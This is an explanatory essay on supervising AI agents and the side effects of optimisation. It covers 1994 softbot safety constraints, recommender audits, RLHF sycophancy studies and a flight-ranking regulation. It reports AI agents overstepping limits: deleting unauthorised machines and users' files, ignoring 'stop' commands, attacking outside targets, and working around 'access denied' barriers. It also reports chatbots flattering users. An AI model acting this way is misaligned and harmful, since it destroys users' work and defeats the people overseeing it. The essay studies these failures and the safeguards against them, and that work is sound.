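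Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by using shortcuts. They treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. When a task involved something unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another, however, insisted on understanding and approving each line of code because colleagues' decisions depended on it.

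Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code an agent can produce. But a test only finds the faults its author thought of, and the agent sometimes writes the test. Skimming also helps least when the developer doesn't know what a mistake would look like.

The study describes what some skilled users did, but it does not measure how common each habit is or how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small tasks are probably why live monitoring seemed optional. By late 2026 people were leaving agents to run for hours, so the results may be a poor guide to how people supervise longer jobs.

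Dhanorkar and colleagues cite Green but not Bainbridge, and neither of Anthropic's two posts cites research on control rooms or vigilance. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* does apply Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents and credits her original paper.

### Who checks the automated check

The obvious response to Anthropic's figures is to have software approve commands instead of people. Bainbridge's 1983 paper supports part of this idea, since it recommended automatic alarms for rare events that somebody must notice quickly. An automated check that works equally well on the first command and the five-hundredth is a good example. It is very probably an improvement for users who would otherwise click "approve" without reading, or switch the prompts off.

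Auto mode still leaves open the question of who notices when the alarm fails. In the tester study, the check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. In auto mode, no prompt would have appeared for those, so the user would have learned of the mistake only from its effects. Having the user approve everything again wouldn't help much, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

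Auto mode also leaves people with the kind of work Bainbridge predicted. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. So people handle the cases the software couldn't resolve and those where a mistake would do the most harm, but they have approved few of the routine commands that might have taught them what is normal. However, someone who sees two prompts a week may read them more carefully than someone who sees 50 in an afternoon. Anthropic's data can't show which effect is stronger, because all the testers were seeing routine prompts.

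Asking the user about every blocked action would bring back fatigue. Suppose that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the error rates of its earlier version, the check would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Anthropic avoids most of these interruptions by first letting the agent look for another way to do the task.

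Testing the check regularly is more promising than having someone watch it. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, two weeks to look for dangerous actions that the check would miss. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again, partly on cases Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Testers don't need to be faster than the software. They also don't need to stay alert for a rare event, because they choose the cases and know the right answers in advance.

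This is closer to the evidence Green wanted that a safeguard works before anyone relies on it. But the test was less independent than Green wanted, since Anthropic commissioned it and published the result itself. The results also apply only to the version Apollo tested and to dangers that resemble its test cases, so someone has to repeat the work as the agents and the check change.

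## Software agents and unintended damage

Anyone who checks an agent's actions needs a standard for which ones are harmful. Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to write one while building agents that could delete a user's files. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, even if ordered to. They wanted a version of this rule that a program could follow without an impossible amount of computation.

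### Softbots

A "softbot", or software robot, pursued a goal by issuing commands to a computer. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal described one called Rodney, which worked on the UNIX operating system, in *Building Softbots for UNIX*. They had written formal descriptions of more than forty UNIX commands, stating what each required and what it would change or reveal. Rodney's planner searched these descriptions for a sequence of commands that would achieve a given goal. A later version also used the internet. It could take a request such as "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", find the Mitchells who worked there, and ask the user to choose if there were several.

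Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, thought the greatest danger lay in the planning ability itself. A good planner guaranteed that its plan would achieve the goal, but many plans could achieve the same goal with very different side effects. For example, a planner told to find a file named "core-dump" could rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump" and report success. If the user then asked it to delete that file, the paper would be lost.

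### The two constraints

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint that a user could impose on an agent whatever its goal. A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Call the state of the world when the agent receives its order W₀, and the state after the plan's jth action Wⱼ. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every action and every object,

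if C holds for the object in W₀, then C holds for it in Wⱼ.

This constraint protects only what was true at the start. If C is the requirement that a person's files be private and one is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private, but it mustn't expose any others. Such constraints can never conflict, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing.

A *restore* constraint is weaker. The agent may make condition C false along the way, but C must hold again in the final state unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, a softbot could uncompress old mail files to search them as long as it compressed them again afterwards.

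The two also differ in priority. An agent should refuse an order if the only way to carry it out breaks a dont-disturb constraint. But it should still carry out an order if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

The planner enforces dont-disturb while it builds the plan. Before adding a command, it compares the command's effects with each constraint and works out when an effect would break it. If it finds a threat, it has four options:

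- Disavow: add the command anyway, because the effect was already true at the start.
- Confront: if the command has the harmful effect only in some circumstances, make sure they don't arise.
- Evade: add a step that keeps the constraint true despite the effect.
- Refuse: leave the command out and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose a disk is 95% full and the user tells the softbot to bring it below 90%. The user has also imposed this constraint, where ∨ means "or":

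dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The constraint is that anything that is now a file must stay a file unless there is a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, which would free enough space. This would break the constraint, because paper.tex would no longer be a file and there is no copy on tape. The planner can't disavow the threat, because the paper exists, or confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It can evade the threat by copying the paper to tape first. If the computer has no tape drive, the planner has to refuse the command and try something else, such as compressing old files. If nothing else frees enough space, the softbot refuses the user's request.

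For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal and then adds clean-up steps. It also checks these steps for new messes, because wiping a counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. It gives up on any mess it can't clean.

### Weld and Etzioni's doubts

Each check was fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to assigning a value to every outcome, because an agent looking for the best plan might have to examine all of them. But they couldn't say how constraints would affect the whole search. Ruling out commands might shorten it, but might also make the planner search much deeper or never stop.

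They also found a flaw in the clean-up method. The planner might choose a command that makes a permanent mess when another would have made none, and it wouldn't go back and switch to the other command. This didn't happen in the cases they investigated, probably because most commands in those cases were easy to reverse.

A more serious limitation was that the method assumed the agent knew everything relevant about the starting state, could predict the effects of its actions perfectly, and was the only cause of change. Weld and Etzioni's own softbots didn't meet these conditions. Etzioni and colleagues had pointed out that a UNIX system is too large for an agent to know completely, and that other users keep renaming and deleting files. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to weaken these assumptions.

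They were also unsure whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, and how to limit an agent's use of resources when some use is legitimate. Asimov's law also requires a robot to prevent harm, but they expected users to find an agent that did this "extremely annoying". It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working. They hadn't yet built the constraints into a softbot, so the paper offers definitions and an algorithm but no evidence of how well they worked in use.

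### The vase in *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five research problems. It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The robot learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will break the vase for even a tiny advantage.

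Weld and Etzioni's software agent, which deletes a user's paper to free disk space, and Amodei and colleagues' robot, which knocks over a vase while moving a box, illustrate the same problem. Each agent's goal mentions one thing and gives it no reason to protect anything else. Weld and Etzioni let users list what mattered, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything an agent might damage, so they looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

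The simplest penalty, which would measure the distance between the present state and the initial one, was rejected because the agent would resist all change, including changes other people make. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint has a similar problem when the agent isn't the only cause of change. If a colleague uncompresses a file to read it, the constraint, taken literally, requires the agent to compress it again.

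A better penalty would compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as either staying the same or constantly changing.

Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni in only one sentence, near the end, in a list of other calls for work on safety. They noted that the earlier paper was over 20 years old and focused mainly on classical planning. They didn't mention it in their discussion of side effects, where they instead credited Stuart Armstrong's informal 2012 work on "low impact" agents. They also wrote that safety problems of this kind had received "so little study in the past".

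The later paper was written with knowledge of the earlier one but didn't use its contents, so this is neither rediscovery nor really transfer. There was good reason to leave out the planning algorithm, which needs a description of every action's effects. But the priorities don't depend on that algorithm and would have been useful. An agent that is only penalized for breaking a vase will still break it if the reward is large enough, whereas a dont-disturb constraint forbids breaking it however large the reward.

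### Agents that went too far

OpenAI reported a case from its own offices in the system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety tests. A user had authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers). When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that somebody's unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model's assumption that it may do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

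Weld and Etzioni's planner worked on the same assumption, since it could use any command that didn't break a constraint. The assumption was more reasonable for a softbot, because its builders had described every command and could check them for dangers. The user of a coding agent would have had to foresee that it might substitute other machines for missing ones.

Soon after GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, some users reported that it had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had given the model full access to the computer, without automatic review of its commands or a sandbox (which confines its changes to a restricted area), and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called this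 extremely rare but said it shouldn't happen even with full access, and promised more safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Code had made a similar mistake in 2025, when it deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac (Willison, 2025).

A dont-disturb constraint might not have prevented these deletions. The planner's check relies on a correct description of what a command will do, and here the agent's command had an unintended effect. A sandbox is more dependable because it blocks the change even when the agent's prediction of the command's effects is wrong.

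In February 2026, an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a user, Summer Yue, who repeatedly sent "stop" commands from a phone without effect. TMTPost (2026) reported that the safety instructions had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Weld and Etzioni's planner stored constraints separately and checked them before adding each command, so a long task couldn't displace them.

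### Rules against irreversible actions today

A language-model agent can write and run new programs, use unfamiliar websites and send messages to strangers. Nobody can describe all the effects of these actions in advance, so a planner can't check them against its constraints. But somebody had to specify to a softbot that an unfinished paper was valuable, while a language model can often infer this. Developers now rely heavily on that judgement and train models to use it.

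OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes, a requirement that closely resembles a dont-disturb constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly while also avoiding overwrites. The tests are deliberately difficult, but they show that training a model to avoid overwrites is still far from providing the guarantee that Weld and Etzioni wanted.

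OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another safeguard, a confirmation policy that specifies when the model must stop and get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. OpenAI tested models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
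|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model greatly, but Astra showed most of its improvement without it. The zeros are encouraging, but OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't prove a model reliable elsewhere. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious overreach, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested more often than Sol did, but the gap between their results was about as large when OpenAI excluded those cases.

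Explicit prohibitions still work quite well. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Weld and Etzioni's planner, by contrast, would have rejected every plan it could identify as forbidden.

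When the 1994 planner refused a command, it looked for another way to reach the goal. This was safe because every alternative went through the same check. A newer agent that looks for another way after meeting a restriction may be getting around that restriction. In tests where the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol tried to work around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

Newer work therefore keeps the dont-disturb constraint as a rule about what agents shouldn't do, but mostly without a guarantee that they will follow it. Less of the restore constraint remains. None of the seven kinds of unintended outcome in OpenAI's workplace tests is a failure to put things back, though programmers can often undo an agent's changes.

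Botti's complaint that developers neglect older agent research is partly justified here, because the 1994 method could still work for agents with a fixed set of tools. An email assistant, for example, might only need to read, label, archive and delete messages. Its developer could describe the effects of those four actions and have an ordinary program stop the assistant from deleting any message that has no backup. The program would still do this even if the language model had lost the user's instructions.

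## Learning from user reactions, in recommenders and chatbots

Weld and Etzioni's softbots pursued goals that a user typed in. Recommenders and chatbots get much of their goal from people's reactions, such as which posts they reply to or which of two answers they prefer. Developers rely on these reactions because they are easy to collect in large numbers and usually reflect something about what people want. But a system trained to get a reaction may get it in ways that don't help anyone.

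### How a recommender comes to serve clicks

A social network has far more posts than anyone can read. For each candidate post, its ranking system estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways, combines the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It learns to do this from past reactions. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

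Suppose that 6% of users would reply to an insult aimed at a rival party and 2% would reply to a clear explanation of a new tax rule. A system that ranks by replies puts the insult first, even if most readers would rather have seen the explanation. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting angry users, because the system counts an angry reply the same as a grateful one.

This is hard to test because an angry feed may just reflect whom the user chose to follow. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension hid the tweets while it collected them. Participants then saw all the tweets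 in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out values are). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranking also selected more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Participants wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18, although Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Across all topics, however, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06. The mismatch between engagement and what people wanted was therefore mainly in political tweets.

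An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. This was almost entirely because people had said they did not want tweets from the other side or tweets hostile to their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties using hostility avoided much of this problem.

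The audit is good evidence of what the ranking selected at the time, but not of its lasting effects. Milli and colleagues mention a separate study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' polarisation over up to three months.

### Why agreement earns reward

Chatbot developers instead ask raters to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers train a "reward model" to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behaviour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One known side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

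Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a modest preference for agreement can grow during this process. In a simple example, a user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or correct the user. Raters favour the agreeable answer in 60% of pairs. Reward models commonly use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

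For this to equal 0.6, agreement must score ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405 points more than correction. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting) by

e^(0.405β) = 1.5^β

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward as opposed to staying close to the original model. The result depends on β and on how often the model agreed before this training:

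| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

The raters chose agreement with the user 60% of the time and correction 40% of the time. With weak training, a model that starts out about equally likely to do either ends up matching that split. With strong training, it agrees almost every time. A model that was already nearly certain to correct the user changes much less.

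A developer can also have the chatbot write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. If each draft is equally likely to agree or disagree with the user, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five agrees, and in this example any draft that agrees scores higher than any that doesn't. A 51% preference for agreement would therefore do as much harm as a 60% preference.

Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, and a reward for accuracy can outweigh one for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example, the developer would subtract 0.405 from the score of every answer that agrees. The developer would still need a way to recognise false claims, because penalising agreement with true ones would make the chatbot disagree needlessly.

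The figure of 60% is fairly realistic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers agreed with the user in three sets of human ratings. Both answers agreed equally in most pairs from two of the sets, and this was also the most common result in the third. Where one answer was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two of the sets and 52% in the third. They often did so when the user was right. The researchers, who worked at Meta, concluded that the evidence weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter.

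That conclusion is reasonable, but a weak preference isn't very reassuring if training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledged that a model might learn to agree in general from ratings that rewarded agreement for good reasons. Who does the rating also matters. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won by 23 percentage points in votes from a public website, but lost by two points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

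### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought the new signal had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test isolating each change's effect.

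OpenAI's checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but results looked good in standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results. OpenAI released the model anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem that came from pleasing users too much. Twitter's internal tests were similarly limited because they showed that people spent more time on the site, but not whether they valued what they saw there.

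OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B results looked good.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and the others got one that disapproved. After eight exchanges, people in the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher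 and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

The experiment had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. It therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They asked people which way they were leaning, then had some consult a chatbot while others got no advice. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them apart. A more sycophantic version brought the choices together less, but still didn't push them further apart than no advice did.

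The two experiments' results are compatible. A chatbot that flatters people can be worse than a critical one and still better than no chatbot, because it gives them information they lacked. The experiments also covered different topics, and people may find it easier to discount one-sided advice about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend.

Both experiments measured immediate effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants were generally more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The effect was small, appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment.

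### When politeness counts as sycophancy

All this research needs a way to distinguish sycophancy from good manners. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some popular measures fail to do so. These measures count signs such as validation, positive wording and indirectness, but people also use such language to show that they have understood a view before disagreeing with it. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness.

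To test this, they had a model rewrite online forum replies that told someone they were in the wrong, making the replies more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. In a separate experiment, 200 people rated receptive rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the preference held even among those who agreed that the person was in the wrong. Training a model to lower these scores might therefore make it ruder without making it more honest.

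The objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues' main measure, which counts whether an answer endorses what the user did, and less still to tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) objected more broadly in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the measures they reviewed tested whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. They suggested calling it "agreeableness bias" when nobody has tested this. Some users want affirming answers, and Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a study of Reddit discussions, that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought them out.

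### Feedback loops

A recommender learns only from reactions to what it showed, much as a lender sees repayments only from approved borrowers. If it starts with a slight preference for one of two equally good videos, it shows that video more often, collects more clicks on it, and may treat those clicks as evidence that the video is better. Milli and colleagues noted that users may also adapt to a ranking by writing the kind of post it rewards, and that they tend to follow accounts it has shown them. The algorithm had therefore partly shaped the chronological feed the researchers were comparing it with.

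A chatbot can create a feedback loop within one conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mathematically models a user who reasons correctly but gets examples chosen to fit what they already believe. Such a user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

Another loop arises when developers train a model on text that models wrote. Suppose one in every 100 documents a model writes contains a rare idea, and a second model learns from 100 of that model's documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea, in which case a third model trained only on the second one's output could not learn it. Real training sets are much larger, so ideas disappear more slowly, and developers can limit the losses by keeping human-written text in the mix. They can also check some kinds of text, such as computer code, before using it.

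Models now also supply some of the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. A small model trained with judges told to emphasise these values showed about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained with judges told to play them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

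### Where the likeness fails

The central problem in both recommenders and chatbots is that developers optimise for users' immediate reactions, because the benefit they care about is delayed and hard to measure. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made this argument about chatbots that give personal advice, and proposed that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term outcomes, such as less regret. Training this mode would require following people for weeks, and it would be hard to tell which of many answers had helped.

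The remedy from recommender research, however, doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. Milli and colleagues wanted platforms to rely less on users' behaviour and more on what users say they prefer. Chatbot developers already do this when they ask raters to choose between answers, and those choices are one source of sycophancy. There was a hint of this problem in the Twitter audit, where people asked about individual tweets tended to reject those from the other political side.

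The harms also differ. Twitter's ranking promoted political tweets that people didn't want, while participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic answers more highly, so users have less reason to complain about sycophancy than about an angry feed they dislike. A ranking system can also only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a supportive answer to any claim. But many questions to a chatbot have a correct answer, so developers can reward accuracy directly, which is rarely possible for a news feed.

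The commercial pressure may also be weaker for chatbots. A network that sells advertising benefits when people stay longer. Anderson and colleagues think usage-based pricing and retention targets give chatbot companies the same incentive, but users seem to like only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and the two researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models.

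### Whether chatbot researchers used the recommender findings

Some chatbot researchers knew the earlier work. Smitha Milli, who led the Twitter audit, co-authored the Meta study of rating data. So did Maximilian Nickel, who had worked on recommenders that try to separate what users value from what merely engages them. Yet the Meta study's main discussion of related work covers only research on language models. Cheng and colleagues credited social media with the lesson that developers must look beyond immediate satisfaction, and cited two studies of it, but only in their conclusion, not in the design of their experiments.

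OpenAI's two accounts of the withdrawn update don't mention recommenders, although its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction closely resembles what recommender researchers had been advising. Its staff may have known that work and seen no need to cite it in a blog post, so the omission is not clear evidence of rediscovery.

Chatbot researchers seem to have taken a general warning from recommender research but few of its methods. The most useful method to borrow is probably the audit's comparison of what a system selects with what the same person says they want. Chatbot researchers could ask users a week or a month later which answers they were glad they got, and compare those with the answers the users had given a thumbs-up.

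## Outside audits and the problem of access

Milli and colleagues could audit Twitter's ranking without the company's help because users let them record their feeds. Almost forty years earlier, the US government had dealt with flight rankings more directly, by ordering the owners of airline booking systems to stop favouring their own flights and to explain the ranking to anyone who asked.

### SABRE and the 1984 rule

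American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised booking system, in 1960. By the mid-1970s travel agents across the country were using it to book seats on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's staff learned that people tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best match. The staff adjusted the ranking to favour American, a practice they called "screen science", and the top result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that favouring the airline's own flights was the competitive reason for creating the system.

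Other airlines could hardly avoid these systems. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, SABRE and United Airlines' Apollo together handled 70% of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that an agency's use of Apollo instead of a rival airline's system raised United's revenue by 13%. United estimated that about half of this increase was business it would otherwise have lost to the rival.

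In August 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted rules barring airline-owned booking systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The rules took effect that November. The last version of the rule, which the Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012) reproduces, also required each system to give "any person upon request" its ranking criteria, their weights and the specifications its programmers had used. Sandvig and colleagues cite the rule as 15 CFR 255.4, but the correct citation is 14 CFR 255.4.

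The rule seems to have worked. In its 2003 comments on the rules, the Department of Justice judged that the ban on biased displays had achieved its goal "without significant enforcement problems or harmful side effects", and recommended keeping it. Some airlines had complained of continuing bias after 1984, but GAO didn't investigate whether they were right. Disclosure probably helped because a flight ranking used a fairly short list of criteria, such as total travel time. A rival airline could check the order on the screen against the published weights, and had the money and motive to do so.

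The rule lapsed on 31 July 2004. The Department of Transportation explained in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) that US airlines had sold their stakes in the booking systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. It thought the systems might well bias their displays if the ban ended at once, so it gave the industry six months to prepare. The expired text was still in the Code in 2012, which makes it easy to mistake for current law.

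Under the weaker rule that followed, eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a flight search site may favour an airline if it says so at the top of each page of results. It doesn't have to explain how its ranking works. Airlines and ticket sellers also need not permit scraping, the use of software to collect information from a website. The rule therefore gives outsiders no right to the information they would need to check a ranking for bias.

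### Five ways to test a system from outside

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure like SABRE's would be enough for internet platforms. Spammers could use a published ranking formula to push their posts to the top. Reading the code also may not reveal what it does. Expert programmers disagreed sharply about how the published part of Reddit's ranking code behaved, and some ended up running data through it to find out.

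The researchers proposed doing this systematically, using the audit study as a model. In a typical audit study, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in whether the name suggests a white or a black applicant. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. A history by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, summarised by Balakrishnan (2022) in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, traces such tests to activists of the 1940s and 1950s, who ran them with the communities affected.

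An algorithm audit, in the broad sense Sandvig and colleagues gave it, is a structured test of a system's behaviour, often without access to its code. They described five designs:

| Design | What the researchers do | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the code | Which rules the system contains | Effects often depend on data as well as code, and companies rarely disclose either |
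| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they saw, or record it with their consent | What real people receive | Hard to tell what caused a difference; users may misremember or be too alike |
| Scraping audit | Send many automated requests and save the results | Patterns in what a site makes public | Nothing is assigned at random, so causes stay uncertain; may break a site's terms |
| Sock puppet audit | Run fake accounts that differ in a chosen respect | Whether that difference changes the results | Fake users may not act like real ones; deceives the company |
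| Crowdsourced audit | Have many people carry out set tasks | Much the same, with human testers | Paying or recruiting enough people |

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, mainly for legal reasons. They found it absurd that hiring a person to act like a computer program seemed legal when using a program to act like a person probably wasn't.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used a sock puppet audit to test whether TikTok complied. They created three pairs of accounts, each pairing a simulated minor with a simulated adult who had the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, of which AI models classified 1,346 as some form of advertising.

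TikTok appeared to follow the law. The minors saw relatively few of the advertisements that companies buy from TikTok, and these showed no sign of being matched to their interests. But they also saw influencers' paid promotions and brands' posts about their own products, which were matched to their interests. This matching was five to eight times stronger than in the bought advertisements that adults saw, and was strongest in videos that the creator hadn't labelled as advertising. The DSA doesn't forbid this targeting because it counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it.

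Pairing the accounts made it possible to compare a minor's feed with an adult's while holding their interests constant. The audit couldn't show why TikTok's system behaved as it did. The system may recommend promotional videos the same way it recommends everything else. Three pairs is also a small sample, and the AI models will have misclassified some of the videos.

Researchers mostly audit the systems they can access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* described code audits as under-explored, even though a growing amount of influential code is public. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that the audits focused on a few platforms, Western countries and English-language content. A lack of reported problems elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

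### Who lets the auditor in, and who pays

In 2014 the greatest obstacle for American researchers was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Website owners could largely decide what counted as authorised. One of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping for research was almost certainly illegal. In the 1970s, by contrast, researchers trying to detect racial discrimination lied to landlords and wasted their time, and society accepted this for the sake of the results.

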